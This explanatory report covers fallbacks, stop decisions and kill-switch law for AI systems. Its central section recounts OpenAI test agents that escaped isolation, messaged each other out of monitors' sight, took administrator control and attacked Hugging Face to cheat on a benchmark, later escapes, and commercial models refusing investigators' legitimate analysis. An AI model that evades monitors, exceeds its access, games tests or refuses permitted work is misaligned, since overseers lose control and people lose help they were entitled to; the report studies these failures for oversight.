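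Waiting times can rise abruptly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 50 agents each answer one request a minute. At 40 requests a minute there is almost no queue. At 80 a minute the queue grows by 30 every minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and a new request will take six minutes to reach an agent. A company can staff for the average number of requests if cars get into difficulty independently, but a power cut makes cars all over a city send requests at once. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had less traffic to handle, and says they worked during smaller outages.

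City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). A Waymo spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that first responders had to move a car themselves in two cases (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*). In January a company representative had told state regulators that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

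The emergency services had a separate telephone line to Waymo, but it was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A second channel for reaching people gives little protection if the same event overloads both channels.

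Many of the cars that stopped at junctions had not reached a minimal risk condition in any useful sense, because they were in the way. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Some robotaxis blocked others, which made them harder to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants treat each car as a separate case. The bank's reviewers could face the same problem if they handled several payments from one stolen card without seeing the connection.

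Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's account supports this, since the cars behaved largely as designed and too few people were available to answer their requests. Parking the fleet earlier might have prevented many of the stoppages, but Waymo does not say in its account when it decided to do so, which makes it hard to judge how many.

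Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This means fewer requests to remote agents without adding staff, but it removes a human check from some crossings. The change is reasonable if the agents almost always approved the crossings, which Waymo could check in its records. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that the outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

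### Proving that people can run the service

Waymo learned the limits of its human support during an emergency. A proposal for petrochemical plants would have operators show, before any emergency, that staff could run a unit for 72 hours without AI and stay within agreed safety and quality limits.

AI in such plants mostly recommends settings, predicts equipment failures and sorts alarms, although in one Japanese field test it directly controlled part of a plant for 35 days. The safety instrumented systems that shut a plant down remain separate from the AI, so the plant can still stop without it, but operators may not be able to keep the plant running.

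The plant would first list what staff lose when the AI is off: the recommended settings, the sorted alarms and the maintenance forecasts. They would still have their instruments, hardwired alarms, emergency stops and written procedures. The plant would then set a target for how soon staff must stabilise the unit by hand, such as within 30 minutes, and test that target in simulations or controlled drills. This covers the stabilising stage, which the driver studies leave out. The plant would also record how many errors staff make without the AI and what share of them have practised working without it. Console operators would have standing permission to switch the AI off when agreed conditions arise, without waiting for a distant team of AI specialists.

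The proposal illustrates this with an imaginary exercise on a distillation column that has used AI for three years. The staff expect to stabilise it within 15 to 30 minutes, but they take considerably longer because the unsorted alarms are hard to follow and newer employees don't know the normal manual settings. One junior operator has seen the column run without the optimiser only in training slides. An imaginary exercise is not evidence that real plants would fail, but it does suggest that some employees may never have learned the manual skill, a problem the colonoscopy studies could not detect in experienced doctors. The proposal also doesn't show that 72 hours is the right length for a test. A bank that can replace a failed model within a day might test for 24 hours, while a plant that depends on a single supplier might need longer.

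Shelby, who doesn't count an unstaffed fallback as a control, also wants financial firms to exercise the human path often enough to keep it viable. He gives the example of a firm that answers customers' questions with an AI assistant but keeps a contact centre large enough to take over. He thinks the main danger there is that the firm will be tempted to shrink the centre below the size the fallback requires. The bank would face the same temptation. If it cut its on-call reviewers from 30 to 15, nothing would change on an ordinary day, but in an emergency they would cover 5% of payments instead of 10%.

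### Work that people can't take over

For some tasks, no realistic amount of staffing or practice will make a human fallback workable. The task may be too fast, as when a shop's card terminal needs an answer within seconds and a reviewer takes three minutes. It may be too large, as the bank's 1,260 employees suggest. Or people may never have done it by hand, because the service became possible only with AI. Requiring a human fallback for such tasks would either prohibit the service or produce the kind of plan that Shelby criticises, one that exists only on paper.

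For a dependency that can't be given a fallback, Shelby proposes planning how to leave the provider and, where feasible, redesigning the system so that another provider's model can replace the current one. That protects the service if one supplier fails, but it leaves the firm dependent on AI. If the service can stop safely, the operator can prepare a minimal risk condition and have enough people ready to deal with the consequences. If it can't stop safely, it needs an automated substitute that doesn't share the main system's faults. An operator with neither a safe way to stop nor such a substitute should keep the AI system's part in the service small enough that people can still do without it.

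People can still help when they can't do all the work themselves. Thirty reviewers can't decide 6,000 payments an hour, but they can choose the rule that decides the 5,400 they can't review, check a sample of its decisions, and tighten it when fraudsters discover what it lets through. This requires different skills from reviewing single payments, so the bank would have to train people for it separately.

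## Deciding when to start a fallback and when to end it

When the alert reaches the bank's duty manager at 3 a.m., she can't be sure the agent is dangerous. Stopping it would disrupt the service needlessly if nothing is wrong, but waiting would let losses grow if something is. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such choices, the cost-loss model, which gives the probability of danger at which acting becomes worthwhile.

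Let *C* be the cost of stopping, *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous system running, and *p* the probability that the system is dangerous. Assume that a stop averts the whole loss. Stopping costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Carrying on costs *L* if the system is dangerous and nothing if it isn't, which is *pL* on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

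Suppose the bank would lose $40 million by leaving a dangerous agent running. Without a substitute, stopping the agent costs $4 million in fraud and lost business, so the bank should stop it if the probability that it is dangerous is above 10%. If the old fraud rules and the on-call reviewers are ready to take over, stopping the agent costs $400,000 and the threshold falls to 1%. These costs are invented, and a real bank would have to estimate its own from past outages and trials.

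The threshold rises if the stop comes too late to prevent all of the loss. If half the damage has already happened, stopping saves only $20 million, and the thresholds double to 20% and 2%. The rule also compares average costs, so it sets the threshold too high for a loss that would bankrupt the bank. The threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts, which creates the skewed incentive that Scher described. If customers and other banks would bear $30 million of the $40 million, a bank that considers only its own share will wait until the probability reaches 4%, even if it has a substitute.

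A lower threshold means acting on weaker warnings, which are more often false. Suppose the agent is dangerous on one day in 1,000, and a monitor raises an alert on 95% of dangerous days and 1% of harmless ones. In 1,000 days it will raise about 11 alerts, only one of them real, so an alert means roughly a 9% chance of danger. Without a substitute, the bank should investigate but keep the agent running, because 11 stops would cost about $44 million and avert only $38 million in losses. A substitute cuts the cost of those stops to $4.4 million, so the bank should then stop the agent at every alert, even though most are false.

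A monitor can still be too sensitive. If a new setting caught 99% of dangerous days but flagged 5% of harmless ones, the bank would stop about 40 more times in 1,000 days. Those extra stops would cost $16 million and prevent an average of $1.6 million in losses. Frequent false alarms also tire the staff, who may hesitate at the next alert after ten needless stops.

### Signals of danger

An outage calls for little judgement. The agent has already stopped working, so switching to the substitute costs almost nothing extra.

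Falling quality is harder to notice because the bad answers, like the bank's wrong refunds, look like ordinary output. Shelby calls this "silent degradation". It can begin when the cases a model handles change or when the provider alters the model. In his example, a lender starts serving a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application promptly, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. Because the model keeps running, a limit on hours of downtime would not detect the problem.

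Shelby recommends that firms monitor the model's inputs and the calibration of its outputs, and decide in advance how much miscalibration counts as a failure. A fraud model is well calibrated if about 5% of the payments it rates as 5% likely to be fraudulent turn out to be fraudulent. But the bank may learn of a fraud only weeks later, when a customer checks her statement. The 600 payments a week that its reviewers decide without seeing the agent's answer provide an earlier signal. If the agent normally gets 1% of them wrong, the reviewers will find about six errors a week. A jump to 18 is very unlikely to be chance, but a rise to nine could easily be, so a small decline in accuracy may take many weeks to confirm. Replaying a suspicious case may not help, since the same input can produce a different output.

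A single security alert rarely proves that something is wrong, because harmless programs also open unusual connections and request unusual permissions. Several alerts about the same agent within an hour are much stronger evidence, if someone looks at them together. Reports from outside can reveal harm that the operator can't see. For example, a customer who receives a refund she never asked for knows that something is wrong before the bank does. She will probably tell the contact centre, so its staff need a quick way to reach the people who can stop the agent.

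### Automatic triggers and human decisions

Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which halt trading automatically when prices fall past thresholds that everyone knows in advance. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index during the day halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it again. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The breakers halted trading four times in March 2020.

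Traders who know the thresholds can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused stock trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on its first day and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading. Critics blamed investors who had rushed to sell before the halt, and the regulator suspended the scheme within a week. A trigger can also miss problems it doesn't measure. If the bank automatically suspends refunds when the agent issues more than 120 an hour, it will catch an agent that issues too many but not one that sends the usual 60 to the wrong people.

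People can weigh evidence that no rule covers, but they sometimes fail to act when the danger is obvious. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, his shirt tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

OpenAI now combines automatic alerts with human decisions for the models it trains and tests. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

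A deadline like this limits the cost of investigating. The *C*/*L* rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but the duty manager can also wait for better evidence. Suppose the $40 million loss would build up evenly over ten hours, any stop costs $400,000, however short, and she puts the chance of danger at 5%. If her staff can settle the question in an hour, waiting costs an average of 5% × ($4 million + $400,000), or $220,000. That is less than the $400,000 cost of stopping now, so it is better to investigate first. If they need two hours, the average cost of waiting rises to $420,000, and she should stop the agent at once.

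A provider's automatic stop can also create an emergency for its customers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a built-in monitor meant to stop actions that appear unauthorised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that such safeguards will occasionally stop legitimate work, including tasks that seem to have little to do with cybersecurity. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through a company's own software stops without that option. If the bank's agent ran on Astra, the bank would need to detect such a stop and start its own fallback, even if the stop was a false alarm.

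### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. They got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test.

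OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how significant the message board was.

OpenAI's technical report describes another warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected something scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. The next day, after finding that the agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, staff took it offline and revoked the agents'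 credentials. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had regained access to the internet.

The June 27 decision looks wrong by the *C*/*L* rule, even given what the responders knew at the time. No customer depended on the test, so *C* was little more than a delay, and agents were already taking unauthorised actions. The responders may have judged *L* by the damage so far, which was confined to OpenAI's research systems.

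The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. The company's later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to software that uses language models to sort security signals and connect related ones. However, the connection came late. The company's fuller report, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), found that several monitoring systems had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised their priority enough to show its full extent. The last recorded action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

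Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. When its investigators then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team fell back to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own servers, and advised other companies to have such a model vetted and ready.

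Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping its ExploitGym runs, though it had still seen no sign that they were connected to the intrusion. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the attacker was its own agents.

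Identifying the source had taken seven days from the end of the attack and four from the public announcement. Hugging Face could protect its own systems during that time, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, which went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. After July 20, OpenAI first removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software stores they had used for messages. By July 23 its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

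Most of the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. It asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but only from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the June 27 decision.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, and a new attack may look different. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and in June they did not. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its system flagging a problem and allows another 30 minutes for the response. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on July 11, or about 320 an hour, so the agents could have done a lot before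 a pause. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

### Returning to service

OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 after repairing the flaws it knew about, but without understanding how the agents were working together. Ending a fallback is a separate decision from starting one, with its own costs and evidence. *C* is now the cost of keeping the system stopped for longer, and *p* is the probability that it is still dangerous. If another round of checks would cost the bank $400,000 in reduced service, the agent should stay off until the chance that the repair has failed is below 1%.

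With stock-market circuit breakers, nobody has to decide when to end the fallback, since trading resumes after a fixed time whatever caused the fall. A pause may be enough to calm a panic, but it won't repair faulty software. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better model for AI systems, because regulators lifted it only after approving changes to the plane's software.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration waited two more days, until satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities between the crashes.

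The agency lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months, based on specific corrections. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors, acted only once per event and could not overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its airline had to install the new software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. The wiring had not caused either crash, but reviewers found the problem while the fleet was on the ground. Pilots also needed new training, including simulator time.

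Such a list makes it possible to check each aircraft, but it covers only the faults that someone has found. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because of a manufacturing error unrelated to MCAS. Anthropic set a similarly specific condition for itself when it restored Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked the reported bypass. A fault in an AI model can be harder to correct this way because engineers often can't identify the part that causes it, so they have to judge the repair by testing how the model behaves.

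Suppose the bank's agent has undergone a repair that has a 20% chance of having failed. A test catches 90% of failed repairs and passes every good one. Out of 1,000 such repairs, the results would be:

| Stage | Failed repairs remaining | Good repairs | Chance that the repair has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After passing one test | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| After passing a second, independent test | 2 | 800 | 0.25% |

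One pass leaves too much doubt to meet the 1% threshold, but two passes are enough. If the bank had no substitute and another round of checks cost it $4 million, the threshold would be 10% and the bank should restart after the first pass. Having a substitute therefore gives the bank time for the second test.

The second test helps this much only if it is independent of the first. Suppose half of the 20 failed repairs that passed the first test have faults that neither test can detect. The second test would then catch nine of the other ten and leave 11 failed repairs among 811, or 1.4%, which is above the threshold. Running the same test twice may add almost nothing, so the bank should have a different team write the second test with different cases. Even that may not be enough if the danger is misalignment, because a model that recognises when people are testing it could pass any number of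 tests.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has had to decide when to end a fallback in its own research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately for each kind of work whether it was safe to resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

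Each kind of work had to meet new standards for isolation, network access and monitoring before it could resume. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. For the largest training run, it also wanted evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended and the safeguards worked. It restarted the largest run on August 28, but as of September 1 was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

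These safeguards did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That condition is much less specific than the aviation agency's list, and OpenAI itself decided when the condition was met.

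The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI tested the repair by setting teams of AI agents to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own settings, which allowed them to move between systems and reach the internet. After fixing these weaknesses and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1. In late October it said it had barred internet access for this training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

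OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may still exist. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. If OpenAI's own agents had missed these, the outside review worked as a second, independent test should. Finding new faults is still a reason to repair them and test again before relying on the result.

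## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its training in September 2026 and when to resume. No American AI law gives anyone else the power to halt a running system, and people disagree about who should have it. Perez divides the problem into four questions:

- What can people stop, and what harm might the stop itself do?
- Who may order a stop, and who may contest it?
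- What evidence is enough to justify one?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

For an escalator the answers are easy, because any bystander can recognise the danger and press the button.

In a chemical plant, a worker who sees a danger may have no authority to shut down the process. American federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers who notice a leak have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. California changed its rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any refinery employee in the state may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

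The bank has a similar gap. When its agent starts issuing wrong refunds, contact centre staff hear about it first but can't revoke the agent's permission. The provider may have changed the model the day before without the bank knowing. The bank can stop the refunds, but only the provider can withdraw the model. Perez argues that no existing arrangement brings this knowledge and authority together.

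### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with its diverting classifiers. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies under a programme run with the government.

Three days later the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models for every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone.

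The government cited national security and a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding. It published neither the directive nor its legal basis. An executive order on frontier AI from earlier that month did not provide a legal basis. It does not specify who may halt a deployed model, and it expressly declines to authorise mandatory government approval before release.

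Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government began to loosen its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with the new classifier that blocked the bypass. No published rule had set out in advance what Anthropic would have to prove to restore access.

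Each of Perez's questions caused trouble. Anthropic could block particular subjects but not users of particular nationalities. The Commerce Department used its export powers to halt a domestic service. The two sides disagreed about how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a service that, by Perez's account, hundreds of millions of people used. They also disagreed about who should make the final decision on the model's safety.

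Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, which supports its claim that the ability was not new. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result, and the government has published nothing that would let anyone check its account.

That month the government also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to postpone the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so under protest. The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements to give it early access to models. A company that yields to a request may be worse placed than one that receives an order, because it has no formal decision to appeal.

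### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

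In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the other 241, companies chose to stop 76 themselves, government agencies stopped 58, courts stopped 41, and cloud companies and other infrastructure providers cut off 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32. In a typical company stop, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. A Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

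Perez then examined why 972 cases had no stop. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority for it did not exist. The balance between the two depended on the harm.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
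| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of a legal gap. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it. The Tesla that drove under a lorry while on Autopilot in 2016 is an example of a technical gap, because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky. Owners can usually switch off their own software, so many of the legal gaps are probably cases where nobody has the power to make an unwilling owner do so.

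The share of incidents in which authority was missing also fell as systems became more autonomous, from 87% for systems that only produce an output to 14% for agents. This suggests that a law giving someone the power to stop agents will achieve little unless engineers also build a way to stop them. But the figure for agents is based on 35 incidents, and only six of the 30 with a technical gap involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so the study provides little evidence about systems like the bank's.

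Stops occurred in 32% of incidents involving agents and 18% of those involving the least autonomous systems. Perez found only two incidents in which a system seemed to resist being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco.

The study has serious limitations, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database contains only reported incidents, which are an unknown share of the total. A company that quietly stops a system before it does harm will rarely appear in it, so the 80% doesn't measure how often harmful AI goes unstopped. The database also overrepresents recent and highly visible harms, such as deepfakes.

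The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. After correction for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was and what kind of harm it had caused than on what had stopped it. Perez also checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

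The split between legal and technical gaps is even weaker, because no measure of agreement exists for it. It also depends on how Perez chose to classify deepfakes and other AI-made content that spreads through platforms. He counted these cases as legal gaps because he judged that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. He acknowledges that software can't reliably screen out such content beforehand, and that a reader who gives this more weight would classify many of the cases as technical gaps.

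Perez replies that the overall pattern holds among the incidents on which both models agreed. He also decided other borderline cases against his own argument. Deciding them the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

The study's definition of a stop is also debatable. It includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. It excludes a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one ran into a small child, because the harm was already complete. These cases look quite similar. The study is good evidence that institutions stop AI systems more often than automatic switches do, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

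### Laws that require a way to stop

Perez also surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company safety policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. His count includes laws that have passed but are not yet in force.

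Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws allow a stop order against a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, cutting off a flow of information or revoking a customer's licence. In their voluntary frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to delaying or withholding a dangerous model, but the frameworks don't provide for halting one that is already running. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 therefore went beyond the commitments in its framework.

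Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build in a way for human overseers to interrupt it. Under Article 26, the deployer must suspend use if it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. Neither article gives public authorities the power to stop the system or sets rules for when it may restart.

Authorities have separate powers over what companies may sell. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, the national authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority itself must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. This deadline works better for a missing safety document than for an emergency, because an agent working at the bank's rate would review about three million payments in those three weeks.

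Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one the bank's agent runs on, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore remove a model from every deployer at once, but Article 93 is not connected to the stop mechanism in Article 14.

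Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closer to an emergency power. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. However, the minister in charge may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated staff or procedure, could meet a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how such a shutdown might work.

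Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities may also order a suspension or recall, so they can act if a company hesitates, but only after a serious incident has occurred.

China's 2026 rules for humanlike AI services also divide the power to stop a service between providers and regulators. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records, and regulators can order a stop if the provider refuses to make corrections. Perez observes that the rules mainly serve to control information, so they provide for cutting off services and users but don't address how to halt the underlying system.

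### Bills and proposals in the United States

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, the AI safety law the state passed the following year, contains no binding stop requirement.

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that operators would have to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce computing power, disable individual abilities and shut the model down completely. As part of a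 stop, they might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a stop after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Incidents that would justify an order include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct by an AI system that caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify.

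An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first require a company to disable one of a model's abilities. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then inspect. The Next Web reports maximum fines of $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for defying an order to use one.

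The bill might not have covered either of the year's best-known emergencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. In the June emergency, people had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which doesn't clearly match any of the bill's triggers listed by Anadolu Agency. Congressman Ted Lieu has also said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

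The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the developer decide whether to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried on September 16 to speed up the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

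Two other federal proposals would give the government emergency powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". In November, three House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

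In California, Newsom's office released recommendations on November 18, 2026 that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement them. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects that neither "emergency" in the California proposal nor "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act outline specifies what evidence would be enough. Whoever holds the power would have to decide that under pressure.

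The table compares the main rules with the latest reported status of each at the end of November 2026.

| Rule | Who may order or carry out a stop | On what evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The deployer and its human overseers | "Reason to consider" that the system presents a risk | Enacted in 2024, with duties that take effect in stages |
| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central agency asks, and the company must normally comply | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
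| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer, the provider or a government agency | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary orders, and the company complies | A listed loss of control, ten deaths or $100 million in damage | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's judgement | Blocked from fast-track passage in September |
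| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July, not passed |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Not yet a bill |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends in January, when he will join the House Democratic leadership. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### Companies, regulators or both

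One argument for leaving the decision with companies is that they can act quickly, since a provider can see its own logs and cut off a model within minutes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Kill Switch Act would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in five days.

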